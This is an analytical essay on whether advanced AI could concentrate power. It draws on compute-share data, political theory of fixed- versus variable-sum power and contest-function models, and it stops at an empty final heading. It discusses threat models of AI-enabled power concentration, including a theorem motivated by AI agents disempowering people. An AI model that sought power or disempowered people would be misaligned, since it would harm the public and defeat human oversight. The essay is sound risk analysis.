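# Fixed or growing resources: how far could advanced AI concentrate power?

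## The question and the three meanings of "finite"

In some arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could concentrate power, power means a share of something fixed, such as chips, territory or votes, so a leader can gain only what someone else loses. In others, it means the capacity to mobilise resources. If AI enlarges every resource, a leader might then become far more powerful than others without reducing their power.

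Both start from the fact that large undertakings have always needed many people, who could refuse to take part. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million today. If AI systems, and the machines they direct, could do such work in place of people, whoever ran enough of them would need far fewer people's consent. The supply of this automated labour depends on compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. But the same systems could also make almost everyone richer. It is quite possible that both will happen, in which case the answer depends on what "concentrated" and "finite" mean.

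### What counts as concentrated power

The 80,000 Hours profile describes an endpoint: a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. This is a demanding standard. Seizing one government would not meet it, since no single institution decides everything today, not even the most powerful state. For a sense of how far off the endpoint is, Hadshar notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1%. Her example is Walmart, with revenue of $680 billion in a world economy of $110 trillion, or about 0.6%. (Revenue includes what Walmart pays its suppliers, so even that figure flatters the company.)

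In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the ability to get one's way despite resistance. The word "including" makes their definition wider, so that it covers both *power over*, the ability to get one's way against the resistance of others, and *power to*, the ability to bring about an outcome whether or not anyone resists. For example, a country needs *power to* if it is to rid itself of malaria, and *power over* if it is to make a neighbour give up a river.

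In their definition of the extreme case, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower a majority of people severely, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The dispute over fixed and growing resources is mostly about how acquisition leads to disempowerment. If power is fixed-sum, meaning that one actor's gain is always an equal loss to others, then acquiring it already disempowers somebody, and the only remaining questions are how many people and how badly. If power is variable-sum, so that everyone can gain or lose together, a leader can acquire a great deal while nobody else loses anything, so a separate argument is needed to show that disempowerment follows. Stead and Hobbs distinguish acquisition from disempowerment, holding that power does harm only when someone exercises it to disempower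 others. That seems mostly right, although an actor that everybody expects to win may get its way without doing anything.

Other definitions include wealth. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, has a single category for the centralisation of power and the unfair distribution of benefits. This is convenient in a survey, but growth could make people richer while power becomes more concentrated. 80,000 Hours considers a future in which most people live better than today's richest but have no political say. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise allow that humanity could permanently lose its influence and stay prosperous. So it is better to define concentration of power without reference to income, as a rise in the share of decisive power that one actor or a small group holds. "Decisive"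 power is the power to determine what happens when people want different things.

### Three meanings of "finite"

The claim that AI's resources are finite can mean at least three things, and people can easily establish one and then argue as if they had established another.

It can mean that the resource is *limited at a given moment*. Only so many chips are running today, and a chip that is training one company's model is not answering another company's customers. Prices show this kind of limit. In the first months of 2026 the price of an hour on a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates the quantities of chips, money and power going into AI.)

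"Finite" can also mean that the resource is *fixed over the period that matters*, so nobody can add to it before the question at issue is decided. Compute generally doesn't fit this description. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025. Compute was still scarce because demand was growing too. A shortage affects who gets compute today, but we can't infer from it how much there will be next year.

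The period that matters depends on the contest. Epoch AI allows one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its first use in a data centre. In a three-week crisis, the world's compute is therefore effectively fixed, and a government that wants more has to take it from other users, whereas over five years it can build more. Stead and Hobbs list gradual, rapid and instantaneous ways to gain a lead in AI software, and give hacking as an example of an instantaneous one. The same stock of chips would count as growing if the lead were gained gradually and as fixed if it were gained instantaneously.

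Finally, a resource may be *bounded in the long run*, with a ceiling that no amount of investment can lift. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, and he assumes that compute is finite at every date but grows without bound. In support, he notes that the world's computers could perform about 10^15 operations per second in 1980 and 10^18 in 2007. An estimate from 2023 puts the figure at 10^21, and it might reach 10^54 in the long run. Since 10^54 is a bound, "without bound" is a simplification, and its accuracy depends on the growth rate. If compute tripled every year, it would grow by the remaining 33 orders of magnitude in about seventy years, though nobody should expect tripling to continue for that long. The ceiling can be ignored when analysing a rivalry over the next decade or two, but it matters for any argument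 about who permanently ends up with what.

Even if compute is scarce, one company's new chips need not be another company's loss for more than a few quarters. But a company can still lose by falling behind while the total supply of compute grows. A few distinctions from economics help explain why.

### Stocks, shares, and things that can be copied

A *stock* is an amount that exists at a moment, and a *flow* is an amount per period. For compute, the stock is the capacity in existence and the flow is the chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the stock by adding up these sales. It converts every chip into an equivalent number of H100s, the most widely used Nvidia chip in 2023 and 2024. It doesn't subtract retired chips, because recent shipments are so much larger than older ones.

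The growth rates of the chip stock and of quarterly additions to it are easy to confuse. The stock tripled in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When a stock triples in a year, two thirds of it is less than a year old at the end. An actor that wins most of the new supply will therefore soon hold most of the total, and one that only keeps its old chips will soon hold a very small share.

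An actor's *level* of a resource can rise without its *share* rising. A bakery may sell more loaves every year and still supply a smaller share of the town's bread if the bakery across the street is growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had compute equal to 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly seventeen times as much. After that increase, OpenAI had somewhere between 10% and 15% of the world's operating AI compute, because everyone else was buying too.

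All actors' levels of any resource can rise together, but their shares always add up to 100%, so one share can grow only if another shrinks. Any kind of power that depends on an actor's share is therefore fixed-sum, even if the resource behind it grows forever. For example, if a parliament doubles its number of seats and every party doubles its members, no party is any closer to a majority.

A resource is *rival* if one person's use of it keeps others from using it at the same time, and *non-rival* if any number of people can use it at once. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a review of the work that won Romer a Nobel prize in economics, gives a gallon of gasoline and an hour of a doctor's time as examples of rival resources, and calculus as an example of a non-rival one. A chip is rival, and a method for training AI systems is non-rival. Others may still lack access to the method, because patents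 can restrict the use of an idea, as Jones points out, and a company can keep its method secret. But if others do get hold of it, the original owner still has it.

The last distinction concerns inputs to production. A baker can use the profits from one oven to buy another, so ovens are an *accumulable factor*, meaning that investing output adds to their supply. The bakery's corner plot on the market square is a *fixed factor*, because no amount of profit will produce a second one. Chips, like ovens, are both rival and accumulable. I suspect much of the disagreement about AI and power arises because some people focus on rivalry and see a fight over a limited supply, while others focus on accumulation and see a supply that keeps growing.

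### Sixty and forty

Suppose that two actors hold 60 and 40 units of some useful resource.

| | First actor | Second actor | First actor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Both double | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Only the first doubles | 120 | 40 | 75% |

If both actors double their resources, each has more, but their shares stay the same. If only the first doubles its resources, its share rises from 60% to 75%, although the second still has as much as it started with. In what sense does the second actor now have less power?

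The second actor keeps its *power to*. If the units are compute, it can use its 40 to run the same AI systems as before and cure the same diseases. It may even be better off, if it can buy things that the first actor now makes more cheaply.

For *power over*, imagine that the two actors are bidding for two building sites beside power stations. Each site goes to the higher bidder, and neither actor sees the other's bids. With 60 units against 40, the first actor can't be sure of getting both sites, because the second might bid all 40 on one of them. The first would need more than 40 for each site, or more than 80 altogether. If both actors' resources double, the first has 120 units but would need more than 160, so it still can't be sure of getting both. But if only the first actor's resources double, it can bid 60 on each site and win both, whatever the second does. The second actor then has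 no chance of getting a site, even though it still has 40 units.

The harm arises because there are only two sites and nobody can make a third, so the growing resource is used to buy something that isn't growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that early leaders in AI might buy up rare earth minerals, or secure places to generate power, before others recognise how important these are. Voting rules can have the same effect without any purchase. If the units were votes and a decision took two thirds of them, the second actor could block it with 40% but not with 25%.

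The second actor can sometimes stay out of such contests and enjoy its 40 units. Two companies that sell different things, or two countries that trade and have no quarrel, may never need to find out who would win. Staying out is much harder when the contest is over something the second actor can't do without, such as its own territory or the laws it lives under.

Epoch AI offers a similar example using actual compute figures, which it calls a naïve illustration. Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their holdings every year, while the world total triples. Within five years they have about 80%. Calculating the growth over five full years gives 84%, with everyone else's share falling from 80% to 16% even though their compute grows almost 48-fold.

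### What the evidence can settle

We can use conceptual argument to separate kinds of power that depend on how many resources an actor has from those that depend on its share of the total, but not to determine which kind AI will affect more.

Formal models show what follows from a set of assumptions. In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than they were before AI could do all work, yet the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, falls towards zero. This result is useful because it shows that both can happen together. But the model assumes a competitive market in which no one uses wealth to change the rules, so it can't be used to determine whether a falling share of income would lead to a falling share of decision-making power.

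History can show that a mechanism has operated, for instance that rulers gave up some control when they needed people's taxes or military service. But every ruler so far has depended on human labour, and AI might remove that dependence.

We can measure who holds what and how quickly that is changing. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, measures every layer of the AI industry on one index of concentration and finds that concentration rises upstream, from the models to the inputs they depend on. An index like this can't show whether a supplier would get its way in a dispute. The numbers are also rough. Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales mostly span a factor of about two, so a shift of a few percentage points in anyone's share could be noise.

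Past competition between AI companies shows how long leads have lasted. It may not be a good guide to the future, because a leader might keep its lead for longer if AI systems can improve AI systems.

Expert judgement is useful where there is little data, if one checks which quantity the experts mean. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one anonymous expert argues that centralisation is already here, citing the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. That figure is a share of stock-market value, and one would need a further argument to infer a share of decisions from it.

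## Political theory: is power a fixed quantity?

Political theorists were asking whether one actor's gain in power must be another's loss long before AI existed. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read, 2011) surveys their answers. Read, a political scientist, thinks power can be variable-sum, but he concedes that the fixed-sum view has so far produced the richer descriptions of political life. Its critics have mostly only pointed out its flaws.

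### Power as an excess

In the seventeenth century, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes stated the fixed-sum view in its simplest form. He wrote that equal powers cancel out when people contend with one another, so power is only "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Two equally strong people pulling on opposite ends of a rope don't move it, and they still won't if both become twice as strong.

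However, Hobbes gave a different definition in *Leviathan*, where a man's power is whatever means he now has of obtaining some future good. Nobody has to lose for him to obtain it. Hobbes reached the fixed-sum conclusion by also describing a world where good things are scarce and people can't trust one another because nobody enforces the law. Read says it is a separate question whether that conclusion still holds once a government enforces the law.

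The idea also appears outside Europe. In traditional Javanese thought, as Benedict Anderson described it, the universe contains a constant quantity of power, so concentrating it in one place must reduce it elsewhere. The mercantilists, who shaped economic policy in early modern Europe, thought the same of wealth, and concluded that a nation grows rich by making its trading partners poor. Robert Gilpin, a modern scholar of international relations, rejected the premise that wealth is fixed but still treated power as fixed. He argued that two states can both become richer, but that what matters politically is how the gains change their relative positions. John Mearsheimer, of the same "realist" school, holds that every state's overriding goal is to maximise its share of world power.

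If power is a share, it has to be fixed-sum, so realists need to defend the claim that it is a share. They argue that a state's power is ultimately its ability to win wars. In war, as the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz observed, whatever is in one side's interest is exactly against the other's. Read accepts this about war. But extending it to peacetime requires assuming that what a state can get today depends on its chances in some future war, and he thinks we should neither embrace nor dismiss that assumption quickly. David Baldwin, another scholar of international relations, rejects it because an army that is very effective in one dispute may be worse than useless in another.

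William Riker applied the fixed-sum view to democracies. He admitted that political rivals have common interests, but proposed ignoring these to study one precise problem, how to win. This simplification is reasonable for a theory of coalitions. But it's easy to forget, and then the rules that lead losers to accept defeat seem to need no explanation.

### How a neutral definition becomes fixed-sum

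In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. This definition doesn't require B to suffer. A teacher who gets a child to read has power over the child in Dahl's sense, even though the child is better off.

Applying the definition requires knowing what B would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe. Dahl and the others who debated power in American communities assumed that B would have followed B's own preferences or interests. On that assumption, the best evidence of A's power was B acting against those preferences, and the best place to look for it was an open conflict with a winner and a loser. The data therefore left out the teacher, although the definition had included her. Read locates the change in this method of measurement.

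Dahl's critics went further in the same direction. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that people can also exercise power by keeping an issue from coming up for decision. In 1974 Steven Lukes added that they can shape what others want, and he defined power as affecting someone contrary to that person's interests. By this definition, all power over people harms them. Lukes withdrew the definition in 2005. He accepted that power may affect others' interests for better or worse, and kept the word "domination" for the harmful kind. Read suggests Lukes changed his definition because, if power always harms those subject to it, oppressed people who organise can at best replace one domination with another.

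Research on AI could easily repeat the mistake. Someone who studies only how AI companies compete for chips and customers will find fixed-sum power, because this method can't detect any other kind.

### Power as something people produce

The fullest variable-sum theory is still that of the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who developed it in reply to *The Power Elite* (1956) by C. Wright Mills. Mills had argued that a small, privileged and irresponsible group was gathering the real power in the United States. Parsons disagreed partly about the facts. He thought Mills had fundamentally misunderstood a pluralistic democracy, according to *Parsons's Critique of the Power Elite Thesis* (Scott, 2017). He also objected to Mills's idea of power, because Mills asked only who had it, like an economist who studies how people divide wealth but not how they produce it. Parsons defined power as the capacity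 to mobilise a society's resources for goals to which there is a public commitment.

Parsons explained the production of power by comparing it to bank credit. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, the bank lends the money to firms, and the firms' investments enlarge the economy. In the same way, citizens commit themselves in advance to obeying laws and supporting policies, and the government can then do things it couldn't do if it had to bargain over each one. Coercion backs both arrangements, because a bank that couldn't enforce repayment couldn't lend. His example of new power was the New Deal, the expansion of the American government's economic role in the 1930s. Power can also shrink. A bank fails if too many depositors want their money at once, and Parsons thought that the accusations of the McCarthy years had destroyed political trust in a similar way, leaving less power in total.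 When nobody makes new commitments, one person's gain equals another's loss, so he could treat fixed-sum power as a special case.

Read objects that Parsons explains only how the power of the whole system grows, like an economist who can track GDP but not the income of a typical household. Parsons also gives no way to tell a shared goal from the goal of a privileged group that claims to speak for everyone, and his account of how power grows would fit an oligarchy as well as a democracy. Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, attacked Parsons's comparison of power with money, arguing that power sets one person above another, which money as such does not, and that it rests on a control of force that exists before anyone recognises it as lawful. *`Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) added that Parsons was at least as partisan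 as the people he criticised, since he dismissed most of the disputed points as unimportant.

Even if Parsons was right that the total amount of power can grow, Mills could still have been right that power in America was concentrating in a small elite. A small group can take all of the new power, and even some that others already had.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt also thought of power as collective, but for her it arises when people act together and disappears when they disperse, so it belongs to a group and never to an individual. She argued that a ruler resorts to terror because his power has already gone. Read values her attention to public life but finds her account contradictory. She makes power and violence opposites, then credits the Vietnamese guerrillas with power although they used violence very effectively. She also concedes that a ruler who governs by terror still has a basis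 of power in his secret police and their informers, which implies that even terror has required some people's cooperation.

Read ends with conditions that a better theory would have to meet. It should identify both conflict and cooperation within the same relationship, and describe slavery and dictatorship without assuming good outcomes. Critics of a regime should be able to use it as readily as the regime's defenders. It should explain whether democratic rules merely redistribute power or also create it, and trace any growth in total power to particular people and groups. Read admits that this last condition raises a difficulty, because growth that goes almost entirely to a few is hardly a collective gain. But counting only changes from which literally everyone gains would rule out every reform in which the most powerful lose something, and Read doesn't say how widely gains must be shared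 to count as collective.

### Power over society and power through it

The sociologist Michael Mann adopted Parsons's idea but was much less optimistic. Schroeder's *Introduction* to a book of essays on Mann describes collective power as the power people gain over nature or third parties by cooperating, and distributive power as the power some people have over others. The two can grow together. Mann used Parsons's theory to describe the emergence of the first states, around 3000 BC, as a huge creation of new power. But he thought most of their inhabitants were probably worse off, because they could no longer leave.

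Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, draws a related distinction between two powers of government. *Despotic* power is the range of actions rulers can take without routinely negotiating with groups in society. *Infrastructural* power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he wished with any subject, but he had trouble reaching distant ones. A modern democracy can't execute people on a whim, but it can deduct tax from their wages before they receive them.

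Infrastructural power has grown enormously over the long run. Mann guesses that even the strongest European states of the twelfth century absorbed less than 2% of national output. Despotic power has risen and fallen without a trend. The two kinds of power can conflict. Mann thinks Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union mobilised their societies less fully in the Second World War than Britain did, probably because they gave up some ability to work through society in exchange for power over it.

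Mann sums up how useful central power becomes oppressive as "first function, then exploitation". Groups in society let the state take on a job it can do better than they can, such as organising defence, and later find that they can't control it. In agrarian societies the state usually then lost control of the power it had gained. An army in the ancient Near East could march only about 60 to 75 miles without fresh supplies, so emperors had to rule through local notables, and their officials gradually turned land and offices into private property. Techniques also spread beyond the state. Writing first helped Mesopotamian state officials keep accounts, but traders and small city-states later adopted it and became rivals to the empires. Mann asks whether a modern authoritarian state, which can control its agents far more closely, might keep what it acquires, but says he doesn't know.

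Schroeder reads Mann as arguing that industrial capitalism greatly increased collective power without fundamentally transforming distributive power. If that's right, rapid growth needn't concentrate power. But *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) warns that infrastructural power, the capacity to act through society, can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime.

### Measuring what a country can mobilise

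If power is a capacity to mobilise, a measure of it should count only the resources that are free for use. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that GDP and military spending fail this test because they include what a country must spend on policing, protecting and serving its own people. They therefore exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries. China lost the Opium Wars even though its GDP and defence budget were more than twice Britain's and it had 800,000 troops against a British force of 7,000.

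Beckley proposes subtracting liabilities from assets. In practice he uses a proxy, which ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* describes as GDP multiplied by GDP per person, with the second term standing in for efficiency. If two countries each produce $1 trillion a year, but one has 100 million people and the other has 20 million, the smaller country scores five times as high because its output per person is $50,000 instead of $10,000.

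The formula equals GDP squared divided by population. If both countries double their output and neither population changes, both scores quadruple and their ratio stays at five to one. So the index can measure a capacity that grows for everyone, but comparing two countries' scores still gives only their relative standing. The score also rises steeply when output grows but population doesn't. A country that used automated labour to triple its output with the same population would score nine times as high. This figure is doubtful, because output per person has been a sign of efficiency in economies where people did the work, and nobody knows whether it would be one where machines did. Other measures compare the tax a government collects with what an economy like its own could be expected to yield. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns that rankings and dashboards of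 national power can inspire false confidence, and that seems especially likely where the economy is changing.

### Four cases

Suppose two hostile neighbours each have 100,000 soldiers, and both armies double. If victory depends on the ratio of forces, neither country is any closer to it, as with Hobbes's two people and their rope. But each army can now do more damage, so each country may be able to refuse demands that it would once have had to accept. Baldwin describes the general case, in which A's ability to get B to do something can rise at the same time as B's ability to do the same to A. Both countries have also gained power over a third neighbour whose army hasn't grown, and perhaps over their own citizens. So even in this example, only the outcome of a war between the two is strictly fixed-sum.

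Only one candidate can win a presidential election, however much money and however many volunteers they all have. But the political theorist Mark Haugaard argues that democratic elections increase the total power in a political system, because the loser keeps the capacity to compete again, whereas someone who loses a struggle without rules may remain subordinate for good. Read points out that this works only if losers have a real prospect of winning later. The stakes of an election can also grow even though the contest remains fixed-sum. With a better civil service, for example, any president can accomplish more, which makes losing worse because the winner takes control of more.

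A vaccine programme looks like the best case for the variable-sum view. A country that rids itself of a disease gains "power to", and its neighbours catch fewer infections from it. Nobody else loses the ability to vaccinate, except while doses are short. But Read distinguishes receiving a benefit from having power. A slaveholder may feed his slaves well, but this gives them no power. Likewise, a country that depends on donated vaccines becomes healthier, but if the donor can stop deliveries whenever it likes, the donor has gained power over it. People who lived well on the output of AI systems that others controlled would be dependent in the same way.

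Then there is the tax authority. A pound that it collects is a pound the taxpayer can't spend, which sounds fixed-sum. Over several years it needn't be, since taxes pay for roads and courts, these help the economy grow, and both the taxpayer and the treasury can end up with more. An authority that taxes wages at source also has far more power over each individual than a medieval king's collectors had. Whether the rulers gain despotic power as well depends on who decides how much to collect and what to spend it on. In western Europe, on Mann's account, states built up regular taxation without becoming despotic in the long run, because the owners of property were gaining in capacity too. (Governments that live on oil revenue have less need to strike such a bargain.)

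Rulers can use the same tax system in a fixed-sum contest abroad. *State Capacity* models two rulers who take the risk of war into account when they invest in centralised taxation. It notes that between 1600 and 1800 Britain and France built stronger states, while Poland disappeared. Princes often fought the wars of this period for glory, so subjects could easily have been worse off for paying the taxes that strengthened the state.

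### Fixed objects and growing means

In all four cases, the fixed-sum part comes from the thing at stake. Some objects of power are fixed by their nature. Only one country can rank first, and a country can rise in rank only by passing another. A state could create a second presidency, but the two presidents would have to share the authority of one. Countries sometimes reclaim land from the sea, but this rarely settles a territorial dispute, because both sides want the same piece of land.

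Vetoes are a slightly different case. A constitution can grant any number of them, even one to every member of parliament. But each new veto reduces everyone else's power to get a measure passed, so a parliament in which every member has one can do almost nothing. Read, who wrote a book about one such proposal, thinks a formal consensus rule is a worse problem than the permanent majorities it is meant to fix.

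A Harvard dissertation, *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), argues that everyone's power could in principle increase together, if power means the capacity to carry out one's intentions. It names scarcity, conflict and desire as the practical obstacles. Growth can relieve scarcity and remove some of the reasons for conflict, but it can't do much for people who want to stand above everyone else. They want what sociologists call *positional* goods, such as fame and status, which people value for putting them ahead of others. Even so, two rivals may both be satisfied if each believes they are ahead and nothing forces them to find out who is.

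Many other things can grow for everyone at once, including wealth, health, knowledge and the ability to organise large undertakings. The ability to destroy can also grow for everyone, so something that is variable-sum isn't necessarily benign.

Mann divides power into four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. One participant in the current debate about AI uses this scheme to suggest that ideological, military and political power are closer to fixed-sum than economic power is, but offers this as an impression, without much argument. It is a fair first approximation for military power between enemies, although armies can also deter attacks, and allies can become safer together. It is about half right for political power, because offices are fixed-sum, but the capacity of governments to carry out decisions is perhaps the clearest historical example of power that grew. Ideological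 power is also mixed. Two exclusive religions competing for the same converts can gain only at each other's expense, but Mann thought that the shared norms of medieval Christendom had helped to pacify Europe as a whole. Economic power is partly fixed-sum too, as with market shares and the ownership of particular sites.

So it would be more accurate to sort power by what people are contesting than by where their power comes from. Power from one source can also be used to gain power from another. For example, a company can grow rich while its customers also gain, then use the money to help a candidate win an office that only one person can hold.

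## Models of conflict: when growth for all still favours the leader

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to prove when one actor's power must come at another's expense. Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner give such a proof in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). They wanted to reason clearly about when AI agents would disempower people.

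### Power when goals are opposed

Their definition considers a single agent that might have any of several goals. It takes the best reward the agent could get for each goal and averages these rewards, giving more weight to the likelier goals. An agent has a lot of power in this sense if it could do well at many different things. When there are other agents, the best available reward also depends on what they do, so Stavrianos holds their strategies fixed and asks how well the agent could do in response. In his example of a team project, a member has the most power over the result when colleagues carry out every instruction and the least when they sabotage everything, with most teams somewhere in between. This is a measure of *power to*, but it falls when other people resist.

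A game is *constant-sum* if the players' rewards always add up to the same total. Stavrianos and Turner prove that in such a game the players' powers add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

The players' powers can add up to more than the total score. In chess, suppose that a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and that a tie counts as a win for black, so the scores always add up to zero. If two beginners play, each makes mistakes that a perfect player would exploit. Either of them could therefore win with the right moves, so each has a power of 1 and their powers add up to 2, although only one of them will win. If both play perfectly, neither makes mistakes the other can exploit, so one has a power of 1, the other has a power of −1, and the sum is zero.

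The general proof starts from the fact that a player can always keep their current strategy, so their power is at least the reward that strategy earns. Summed over all players, power is therefore at least the sum of their rewards, which is constant. The two sums are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already doing as well as possible given what the others do. Stavrianos infers that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them.

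The first commenter on the post was underwhelmed. Of course playing a constant-sum game better leaves the other players less room to get what they want, so the theorem seemed to restate its assumption in a clean formal shape. Turner replied that he hadn't found it obvious. He had expected the powers always to add up to the constant, and at first didn't believe the theorem. He also thought it useful to prove the intuitive conclusion with the definition that earlier work had applied to single agents. The commenter then became a little more enthusiastic. The objection still seems right about the conflict itself, which the constant-sum assumption puts there from the start. What the theorem adds is the effect of skill. (Turner has since attached a warning that it is a mistake to treat the rewards used in training an AI system as its goals, so applying the theorem to a real system requires some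 other evidence of what it wants.)

The assumption is about players' goals, not whether resources are scarce. As *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* explains, payoffs in game theory measure how far each player gets what they want, so a fixed quantity of money or territory needn't make them constant-sum. Two laboratories may share a fixed number of chips, but if both mainly want to cure the same disease, one can gain from the other's success. Two runners who care only about winning the same race have opposed goals however rich they both become. The essay instead calls a game "completely adversarial" when no outcome is better than another for some players without being worse for others. A discussion below it suggests saying what a contest is zero-sum *in*. Politics is zero-sum in seats, for example, but everyone may be better governed under some results than under others. Someone who forgets this may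 conclude that anything that hurts a rival must be good for them.

At the other extreme, all the players want the same thing. Stavrianos suspects that the sum of their powers would then be as high as if each player were in their own best case. This can only be true if the players coordinate as well as agree. For example, two friends who want to meet might both prefer the park to the station, but if both go to the station, neither can reach the better outcome by changing plans alone.

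### How resources turn into victories

The theorem doesn't include resources, so it can't show what happens when they grow. To show that, we need a rule that turns the two sides' resources into their chances of winning. Economists call this a *contest function* and have used it to study wars, lawsuits, elections, lobbying and patent races.

*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares two families of functions that relate each side's effort to its chance of winning. In the *ratio form*, which the economist Gordon Tullock had used for competition over political favours, a side's chance depends on the ratio of its effort to its opponent's. In the simplest version, a side that puts in *a* units of effort against *b* has a chance of a/(a+b). In the *difference form*, which is close to Hobbes's idea of power as an excess, the chance depends on how many more units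 a side puts in than its opponent. The formula is 1/(1+exp(−k(a−b))), where k determines how much each unit of lead affects the chance of winning.

Here is the leader's chance of winning when two actors start with 60 and 40 units and k is 0.05.

| | 60 against 40 | Both grow tenfold: 600 against 400 | Both gain 500: 560 against 540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form | 60% | 60% | 51% |
| Difference form | 73% | over 99.9% | 73% |

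Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya state the general rule in *Contest Functions*. Multiplying both sides' efforts by the same number doesn't change their chances of winning under the ratio form, and adding the same amount to both doesn't change them under the difference form. Equal percentage growth therefore leaves the leader's power over a rival unchanged under the ratio form, but can make it almost total under the difference form. In the second case, the weaker actor has ten times as much as before and can do far more with it, but has almost no chance of winning the conflict.

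The ratio form can also strongly favour the leader from the start. Its general version raises both efforts to some power m before comparing them. If m is 3, the leader with 60 units wins 77% of the time, both before and after tenfold growth. As m increases without limit, the larger side's chance of winning approaches 100%. Hirshleifer treats Frederick Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat as this extreme case.

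Jia and colleagues show that each form follows from a different assumption about luck. The difference form results if luck adds to or subtracts from a side's effort by an amount that stays roughly constant as efforts grow. The ratio form results if luck multiplies effort. A storm that sinks 20 ships would bring a fleet of 60 level with a fleet of 40, but would leave a fleet of 600 well ahead of a fleet of 400. A storm that sinks a third of the larger fleet would erase its lead in both cases.

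Some research contests have luck of the second kind. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Baye and Hoppe in which firms run independent experiments and the firm with the best result wins. Each experiment is equally likely to produce the best result, so a firm that runs 60 of 100 experiments has a 60% chance of winning, as does one that runs 600 of 1,000. If AI research worked like this, growth in everyone's compute wouldn't by itself make the leader safer. But the model assumes that one experiment doesn't help with the next.

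Hirshleifer favoured the difference form partly because it allows for peace. In the ratio form, if neither side has any weapons, either can turn an even chance into certain victory by acquiring the smallest amount, so disarmament never lasts. In the difference form, the first weapon improves a side's odds only slightly. In his example, with k at 0.04 and a prize worth 100, two unarmed sides can each expect 50 and neither gains by arming. But his formula implies that if the prize were worth any more than 100 and nothing else changed, both sides would have a reason to arm, so growth can end a peace between equals.

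One side may also submit without a fight. Hirshleifer calculates that if the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first commits about 66 units and the second none. The first gets 93% of the prize, while the second keeps 7% and spends nothing, which is better for it than trying to keep up.

### Which form fits wars and lawsuits

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit an idealised war, on a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference form would apply where the losers can find refuge, information is poor, and the winners get tired or distracted. Most real wars look more like the second case.

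As evidence, he cited T. N. Dupuy's study of battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. Extra strength made the most difference when the two sides were nearly equal, roughly as the difference form predicts. In the ratio form, it makes the most difference while a side is still behind. This is some support for the difference form, but it doesn't show whether an army of 600 beats one of 400 more reliably than 60 beats 40, and the effect of growth depends on that. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) reports that in two sets of historical battles the ratio of forces did not predict the winner well, though this may only mean that troop numbers are a poor measure of effort.

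Massoni, Mildenberger and Pietri (2016) looked for better data in *EVE Online*, a multiplayer game whose developer gave them records of nearly everything its 390,000 players did in one month. In 19,229 battles from that month, another form fit best, one that uses the *relative* difference between the two sides' forces. A side with 60 units against 40 is ahead by a fifth of the total, and so is a side with 600 against 400, so here too equal percentage growth changes nothing. This is the most direct evidence on the point, but it comes from a game whose designers set how much damage each ship can do.

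Economists haven't settled whether the ratio or the difference form better describes real wars. Hwang noted the disagreement in a working paper, and *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang, 2012) later constructed a more general function that includes both. Jia and colleagues explain why data rarely settle the matter. Researchers can count soldiers, but they can't easily measure morale, intelligence or logistics. Effort also responds to how the contest is going. A basketball team with a big lead rests its best players, for example, so one study of American professional games left out those in which a team was at least 20 points ahead after three quarters. Even with good data, the leading functions are very hard to tell apart.

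For lawsuits, the literature contains more derivations than measurements. Skaperdas and Vaidya, whose work Jia and colleagues summarise, model a judge who starts with a belief about whether the defendant is guilty and revises it in light of the evidence. If spending more makes each side's evidence stronger, the chances of winning can take the ratio form. If spending more instead raises the chance of finding a particular piece of evidence, they take a difference form, though not the one in the table. This form uses the difference between two probabilities, neither of which can exceed 100%. Once both sides can afford to find all the evidence, a bigger budget no longer helps. Growth for all could then *reduce* the leader's advantage, and the outcome would depend on the judge's initial belief and the strength of the evidence.

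### Investing in the power to take

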